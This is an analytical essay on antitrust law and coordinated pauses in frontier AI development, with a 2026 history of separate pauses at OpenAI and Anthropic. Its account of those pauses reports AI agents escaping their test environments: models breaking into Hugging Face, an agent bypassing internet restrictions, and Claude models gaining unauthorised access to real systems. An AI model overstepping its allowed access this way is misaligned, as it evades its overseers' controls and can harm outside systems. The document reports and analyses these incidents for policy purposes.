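Suppose Google finds that its new model can attack power grids. Google stops work on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic stop work on any similar models, even if theirs have not failed a test. The pause becomes joint when OpenAI and Anthropic stop too, and that step causes most of the legal trouble.

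### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to show that the companies agreed on something. Two petrol stations can legally match prices by watching each other's signs, but their owners can't legally agree on a price over the phone. The agreement doesn't have to be written or secret.

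Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, nearly always hurt customers, so courts condemn them outright ("per se") without considering the companies' reasons. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, bread gets more expensive, whatever their reasons. Developers that agree not to train or release new models are also withholding products, while their customers keep paying for the old ones.

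A court might weigh a pause's effects on competition instead of condemning it outright. The Supreme Court did this in 1984 with limits on televised college football, because teams can't play at all without agreeing on some rules, though the colleges' association still lost. A pause might also be ruled illegal after such weighing. An engineers' association had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978, the Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

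In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), competition-law researcher Nicholas Felstead discusses that case in relation to Anthropic's offer to pause. He thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry. But they might be more lenient with AI, he says, because the harm would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies.

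The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, but state attorneys general and customers can also sue, and customers who win collect three times their losses. A federal promise not to take action over a pause therefore wouldn't protect the companies from those other lawsuits.

### The four versions of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to set up coordinated pausing. The table gives Felstead's (2025) assessment of the legal risk of each, from *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

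| Version | What makes developers pause | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure; nobody has promised anything | Little, if each developer truly decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers to have their models tested, report failures and pause | Considerable; a court may condemn it outright |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them when one model fails | Uncertain, but easier to defend than an open agreement |
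| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

The mutual auditor arrangement could break competition law even though no developer signs anything with a rival, because courts look at how separate contracts work together. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, although Apple had signed a separate contract with each. Under the auditor's contracts, one company's failed test would stop another's work, which is how a joint limit on output operates. Felstead thinks an independent auditor applying objective tests would at least give developers a plausible argument for the rule of reason.

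Changing the third step might strengthen that argument. When a rival's model failed, each developer could run the same test on its own models and pause only those that failed too. This would look more like a safety standard and less like a promise to stay out of the market while a competitor was in trouble. It would also be a weaker precaution, because the other developers would keep training until they had their results.

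Felstead points out that a pause is more likely to hold if developers commit to it, notify each other, accept checks and face consequences for cheating, but that all of these also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Voluntary pausing is legally safe because nobody has promised anything, but without promises a developer has little reason to expect its rivals to stop.

OpenAI has already made a promise that could raise this issue. In its charter, as Felstead quotes it, OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could lawfully stop on its own, but it also says it will work out the details in case-by-case agreements, and a court could treat such an agreement as a limit on output.

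### A lawsuit over pacing

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow improvements to competing products. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that a slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable.

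The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as quoted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the proposal. He had written that the companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

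The executives' public support for the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement, since each might have supported it without expecting anything from the others. Lehane's confirmation is more useful to the plaintiffs. But The Straits Times reported that day that OpenAI was working with the other two companies on a standards body, which is treated much more leniently under competition law than a joint slowdown. The plaintiffs may also find it hard to prove that customers lost anything, because the companies have kept releasing new models.

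Companies can become cautious about what they say even when the case against them is weak. The FTC has acted against firms that only invited a rival to collude. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, of using a public earnings call to propose a truce to its only competitor. A public offer to pause if others do, like the Anthropic Institute's in June, might carry a similar risk even if nobody accepts it.

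The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts generally protect competitors that lobby together, even for a rule that would limit competition. The four companies could therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a pause that would be legally risky for them to agree on themselves.

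### Safety standards

In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), Herbert Hovenkamp, who co-wrote the leading American treatise on antitrust law, doubts that courts would accept a bare private agreement to restrain innovation, though a grave enough threat might change their minds. He argues that profit-seeking competitors would choose the amount of innovation that earned them the most. He recommends a properly constructed standards body instead.

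About 600 private bodies set standards in the United States, for everything from wiring to building materials, and courts usually judge them by the rule of reason. In Hovenkamp's leading example, a maker of commercial refrigerators challenged a sanitation foundation that had rejected its design. The court sided with the foundation, holding that a challenger must show either discrimination in favour of competitors or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

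Hovenkamp adds that members of such a body may agree not to deploy a product it has identified as unsafe. This comes close to permitting a joint pause on some releases. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI adopted a sound test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, its members could probably agree to hold back any model that failed until it had adequate safeguards. A six-month halt to all frontier training would be much harder to defend, because it would stop safe and dangerous models alike.

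Standards bodies lose this protection when members use them against competitors. In one case Hovenkamp describes, makers of steel electrical conduit organised a vote to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code, regardless of the plastic's merits. The Standards Authority's three founders are among the largest developers, so they would need good technical reasons for any rule that burdened smaller companies or open-source models most.

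The founders' decision to go ahead without government oversight, reported by The Information, also has a legal drawback. FINRA, the body they modeled theirs on, works under a federal regulator. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the commission rates set by stock exchanges, because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised them. An unsupervised AI body could not rely on that argument.

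An industry forum might get some protection from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. A standards body or research venture that notifies the government under this law is judged under the rule of reason and pays successful plaintiffs only their actual losses, rather than three times that amount. But the Act protects the standards body, not the participating companies. Felstead concludes that the Act probably doesn't cover development pauses, because it excludes agreements that restrict the provision of products. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to specific risks, have a time limit and are open to review.

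### The European Union

European law starts from a similar position. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and specifically mentions those that limit production or technical development. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement among AI developers to pause would also limit how fast they improved their products, although it would hold back a dangerous technology rather than a cleaner one.

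Companies can defend an agreement if consumers share its benefits and it restricts competition no more than necessary, without eliminating it. The EU also has a standing exemption for some joint research, but it doesn't cover most agreements to limit output. Felstead mentions the AI Act as another way to raise safety standards, because its duties bind every developer of the most powerful models without any agreement between them.

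### Ways to get permission

The US government could protect a joint pause in several ways, some of which need no new law.

| Route | What it would protect | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter | Any plan the department says it does not intend to challenge | Available, but no letter announced |
| New guidelines from the Justice Department and FTC | Whatever cooperation the guidelines accept | Public inquiry opened on 23 February |
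| Exemption for sharing information | Warnings about threats | Senate bill reported in July |
| Broad exemption | A coordinated slowdown | Companies asked; the administration dismissed the idea |
| Defense Production Act | A voluntary agreement sponsored by the president | Available, with no sign of use for a pause |
| Law requiring a pause | Developers that obey it | None enacted |

Companies can request a review letter by describing a plan to the Justice Department. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. A favourable answer states only the department's present intentions, and customers can still sue. Felstead noted in 2025 that frontier developers had not used this procedure, perhaps because they feared that an inconclusive answer would leave them worse off. The procedure need not be slow, since in 2020 the antitrust agencies promised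 to answer requests about COVID-19 within a week.

Guidelines would help more companies at once. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, welcomed the inquiry but listed output restrictions and the suppression of innovation among the harms to look for. The old guidelines presumed some collaborations lawful, such as those whose members had no more than 20% of the market. Restoring that rule would not protect a pause, because a pause needs nearly all the leading developers to join.

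*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption in July for AI companies that share information about threats. As Mills describes it, the exemption could protect the warning in the third step of coordinated pausing, but not the pause that follows.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about something much broader, an exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the bid "moat-digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption.

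Many competition experts also oppose an exemption, though they are more open to guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel in November. The most common answer was that existing law could handle safety cooperation but agency guidance would be useful. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, other social goals soon would too.

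Informal encouragement from officials does not give companies immunity from competition law. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that government employees who knew of a price-fixing scheme and "winked at" it could not have made it lawful. Officials did not give Google, OpenAI and Anthropic immunity by telling them to agree on standards among themselves.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president consult an industry and approve voluntary agreements that help the national defence. Companies then have a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under such an agreement. The government used Section 708 in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. A president who considered an uncontrolled AI system a threat to national security could try to use it for a pause.

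### Whether the law is what prevents a pause

Amodei is right that some useful forms of coordination need government support. These include a binding joint pause and a shared limit on how fast each company may advance, because both are promises to hold back output. Companies would also take a risk by sharing release dates with each other, even without a formal agreement, because that makes collusion easier.

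But developers can already do much without permission. Each can admit embedded evaluators, publish the evaluators' findings and pause under its own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, and developers could do the same with unreleased models if they kept commercial plans out of the exchange. Felstead thinks most joint testing and sharing of incident reports would survive an antitrust challenge. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that companies have more room for safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

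Each developer could also state in its own safety framework that it will voluntarily pause for three months if independent evaluators confirm that its main rivals have paused. The companies would owe each other nothing and could change their rules at any time. A plaintiff might argue that matching rules adopted after months of talks amount to an agreement, so the companies would have to draft them separately. These rules would give developers less assurance than a contract, but more than they have now.

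Hanley and Rao go too far in calling the exemption request a ruse, since a company that signed a pausing agreement today would face a serious legal risk. Still, if the law were the only obstacle, the companies would probably have brought the Justice Department a specific plan. They do have a reason for caution, because an unfavourable answer could help future plaintiffs. But Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption suggests that the legal risk has not stopped the companies from talking. If they did agree on the terms of a pause, they would need either a president willing to sponsor it or a Congress willing to require it.

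## Why developers have never paused together

By 7 December 2026, no two competing frontier developers had announced a joint pause, through a forum or otherwise. But OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their training, and in August they almost certainly had work on hold at the same time. They had not announced any agreement to do so, and the public learned of Anthropic's pause only when it was mostly over.

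### The calls that came first

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, according to Gizmodo. No leading developer stopped, and Musk announced xAI that July. The letter asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, but nobody had a way to verify one.

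The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for less than a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), but the endorsement committed them to very little.

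### Two pauses in August

OpenAI began halting work immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored more restricted code execution, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

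OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and so was much of the work on Astra, the model that might have reached its highest cyber threshold. Smaller training runs and product work continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

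Four days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as publicly diverging.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks, it had stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It had also halted outside cyber tests of those models. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement.

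Anthropic's two statements are compatible. It had said that its models' growing abilities did not require a pause, and it had paused because its testing arrangements were leaky. But anyone at OpenAI who relied on Anthropic's public statements would have thought for most of August that their main rival was training as usual. The companies nearly paused together in practice, but neither could have been reassured by it.

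Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' statement. They included Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher. Anthropic's own account suggests a more direct cause. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests in July. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and then stopped the risky work. So one developer's openness about an accident probably helped to slow another, without any known promise between them.

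Anthropic presented its own measures, including its pause, as pacing within a company, where managers put safety before speed. It distinguished this from pacing across the field, which would need industry and government to coordinate.

### Nine hours on 12 September

By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. His statement is the clearest sign that a leading developer considered a joint pause.

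According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. in Washington the next day, a Saturday. Musk, who had stayed out of the summer's calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed towards the right path but "the details need working through".

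A joint pause would have required details, but none of the three replies, as Berkowitz reports them, gave a date, a limit on training or a condition for stopping. Berkowitz wondered whether the four men even agreed on what "slow" meant.

Late that night David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". It was a fair test, and both companies have since partly passed it by slowing some of their own work, but they have not coordinated a slowdown.

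Altman made one specific promise. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. By early December, Anthropic was still the only developer known to have evaluators working on those terms.

### OpenAI stops again

Eight days after the endorsements, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. An agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The halt lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

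This was a good opportunity for a joint pause, because four companies had just called for slower development and one of them had stopped its most advanced work for a reason the others could easily understand. There is no public sign that any of the other three stopped too.

The White House accord followed on 29 September, while OpenAI's pause was still in force and its most capable models were idle. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI alongside rivals that had announced no pause, and the accord contained no request for anyone to pause.

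Its first deadlines came in December, after a meeting between the six companies and the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and publish a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

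### What the companies released afterwards

During its September pause, OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) called it one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

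Google sped up its releases. On 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), so that run began around the end of September, just as OpenAI's pause was ending. Google presumably trained at least the first of these models before Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay, so the releases do not prove that it ignored its own advice, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

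Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, then announced the most deliberate slowdown so far. The largest of the voluntary steps Amodei listed on 30 November was a delay to pretraining for the company's next generation of models. Lotz reports that the delay will last until at least January and that, according to Amodei, no security incident prompted it. Roon had asked in September for this kind of pause, one that came before an accident.

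Leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). None of them announced a delay like Anthropic's.

| Halt | What stopped | Main reason | What rivals were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber abilities | Anthropic publicly said it did not need to pause, but was holding back some training |
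| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks | Its models' unauthorised access to real systems | OpenAI's largest run was still on hold |
| OpenAI, 20 September–1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent that got around internet restrictions | No matching pause announced; Google began its run of releases at about this time |
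| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of the next generation, until at least January | Precaution | No matching delay announced; Google and OpenAI had both released models that month |

### Thresholds and triggers

The weakest of the usual explanations for the lack of a joint pause is that no model had reached a threshold for stopping. OpenAI said in August that Astra might have reached one, and confirmed it in September. Forlini notes that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, and the company did hold back much of the work on Astra. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, but its policy did not require it to stop.

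A better explanation is that the companies had no shared trigger. Astra's result obliged OpenAI to act, but there was no agreement on what it meant for Google or Anthropic. The Rundown AI similarly noted that Pachocki's appeal for coordination didn't specify which labs would take part, what would make them slow down or who would check.

The four halts also suggest that a shared capability threshold might have been the wrong trigger. The industry's forums and frameworks have spent three years describing dangerous abilities, but the companies' staff mostly halted training when containment failed. Anthropic in August and OpenAI in September both stopped because a model had accessed something it shouldn't have. Only OpenAI's first pause was prompted by a threshold, and a breach contributed to that one too.

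A trigger based on incidents would be fairly easy to write. For example, the members of the Frontier Model Forum could each pledge to suspend comparable training for a week and inspect their own systems whenever another member reports that a model has escaped its test environment. Under such a rule, Google might have had to suspend training on 21 September. But the rule would give companies a reason to keep quiet about accidents, because reporting one would stop the whole field. It would also give them a reason to report accidents when a rival was about to launch.

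The lack of a trigger therefore explains how the companies could stop separately and never together, but not why none of them has proposed a trigger this specific. OpenAI came closest with its November plan for shared thresholds, which didn't specify the level of the first threshold.

### Checking and competition law

Poor verification is an especially good explanation for why developers did not pause together in August. OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt after it ended, and Anthropic disclosed its pause after most of its training had resumed. A rival that wanted to join either pause would have learned of it too late.

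During their pauses, OpenAI continued smaller runs and Anthropic kept using environments it considered less risky, so counting the chips in use would not have confirmed either pause. METR agreed to review Anthropic's incidents, but neither company announced that an outside party had confirmed its pause.

However, the companies did not need certainty to try a short pause. OpenAI stopped twice with no assurance about its rivals. If it could accept the risk that everyone else was carrying on, it could also have accepted the smaller risk that a partner was cheating. Verification looks more important for a six-month pause than for a two-week one.

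Competition law is a smaller part of the explanation. It makes a signed agreement legally risky, and Anthropic was careful in August to call for a "lawful" mechanism. The consumers' lawsuit of 18 September may have increased the risk. If Anthropic had halted training three days later and said it was following OpenAI, the plaintiffs could have cited that as evidence of a conspiracy.

However, the lawsuit came after the August pauses, and Altman had already said that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption to work on safety. The law also allowed each company to publish a rule for its own conduct that took account of verified pauses elsewhere. No developer has announced such a rule with a definite pause length and trigger. Lawyers may have advised against it, but legal risk cannot be the whole reason, because the companies publicly endorsed a slowdown within hours of each other.

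### Money and share sales

Financial incentives do not always seem to prevail. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused in August, both were preparing to sell shares at valuations that Nolan reports could reach a trillion dollars. On 12 September, Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Some of the companies' commercial interests also favoured a pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without one. A company about to sell shares may also prefer two quiet weeks to another hacking scandal. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Outsiders can't easily tell how much such pressures affected OpenAI's interest in slowing down.

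Money is a more convincing explanation for why the pauses were so short and partial. Most of the halted work resumed within weeks, and product work at OpenAI never stopped. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Anthropic's actions earlier in the year also fit this explanation. The Next Web lists its call for a coordinated slowdown alongside its release of a powerful model it had previously withheld and its filing to go public.

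Gizmodo is more cynical, arguing that calls for a slowdown make the companies look like champions of safety without requiring them to do much. That criticism was reasonable for the statements made in July and August, but it fits the autumn less well, because OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model and Anthropic delayed training its next generation. A sceptic could object that Anthropic announced its delay only after it had listed on the stock market, although a listed company also risks upsetting more shareholders.

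Pausing seems to have hurt OpenAI's competitive position less than many people feared. OpenAI had stopped some of its most important training twice and given up a release, yet in November Artificial Analysis still ranked both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 above Gemini 4 Neon. This one ranking shows that a company can pause for a few weeks and stay among the leaders, though it can't show how far ahead OpenAI would have been without the pauses.

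### Washington and Beijing

ABC News lists President Trump's resistance among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. A binding joint pause would probably have needed his administration's help, and the companies did not get it.

The White House opposed regulation, but there is no public sign that it forbade companies to stop. Sacks challenged them to go ahead without the government, and OpenAI was still welcome at the signing of the accord during its September halt. The December deadlines suggest that the administration influenced companies mainly through what it chose to ask for. It persuaded six competitors to accept the same dates for hiring auditors, so it could probably have pressed them to agree on a trigger as well.

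China is a stronger reason to keep any pause short. In his September essay, Amodei argued that American developers can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that in December he said the United States should pause only if China does too. He thought the chances of that were "very low", but added "we should try".

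Suppose the American lead over China is 13 weeks, an invented figure. A joint delay as long as Anthropic's six weeks would use up less than half of that lead, even if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. A six-month pause would last twice as long as the lead. Competition with China therefore explains much of why neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered a long pause, but little of why they failed to coordinate the short pauses they took anyway.

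Amodei's December condition is also stricter than the Anthropic Institute's June offer, which depended only on other developers at or near the frontier. If China as a whole has to stop first, Amodei is not offering a full pause by the American companies alone, however well they can check one another. They could still agree to slow down, which he continues to support.

### Whether anyone needed a joint pause

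Someone who trusts the companies could reply that nobody has needed a joint pause yet, so the absence of one is little evidence about whether a forum could organise it. The August and September halts were mostly repairs. A company can fix a leaking test environment whether or not its rivals stop training, and a rival with a secure environment would gain nothing by pausing. Most of the people calling for pacing wanted the ability to slow down later.

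The reply is right that the record of 2026 can't show that the companies would fail to stop together in a much worse emergency, when their fear might outweigh everything else. But OpenAI and Anthropic each acted independently that year, giving up weeks of important training while their rivals were free to continue, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no company dares to slow down alone.

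But disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had shown that the faults were not confined to one company. Pachocki's warning in September was about every lab, and the heads of four developers said that day or soon after that the whole field should slow down. By their own account, some shared slowdown was already needed, but they had not arranged one by December.

OpenAI's second pause is further evidence that separate repairs were not enough. Another OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions within about five weeks of the company announcing tighter isolation and monitoring. The new agent may have been more capable, and OpenAI did notice and stop. But the company alone had decided how much time it needed in August, and it seems to have allowed too little. Freedman had warned that the length of these efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify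 alignment internally.

The unilateral pauses did not test whether a developer can stop for months. For two weeks, it can rely on its lead, its customers' patience and the fact that nobody builds a new generation of models that quickly, but it can't rely on those for six months. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the August pauses were a good first step but that the frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's delay, which runs until at least January, will be the longest test so far of what rivals do when a leading developer holds back in advance. By early December, neither OpenAI nor Google had announced that it would wait as well.
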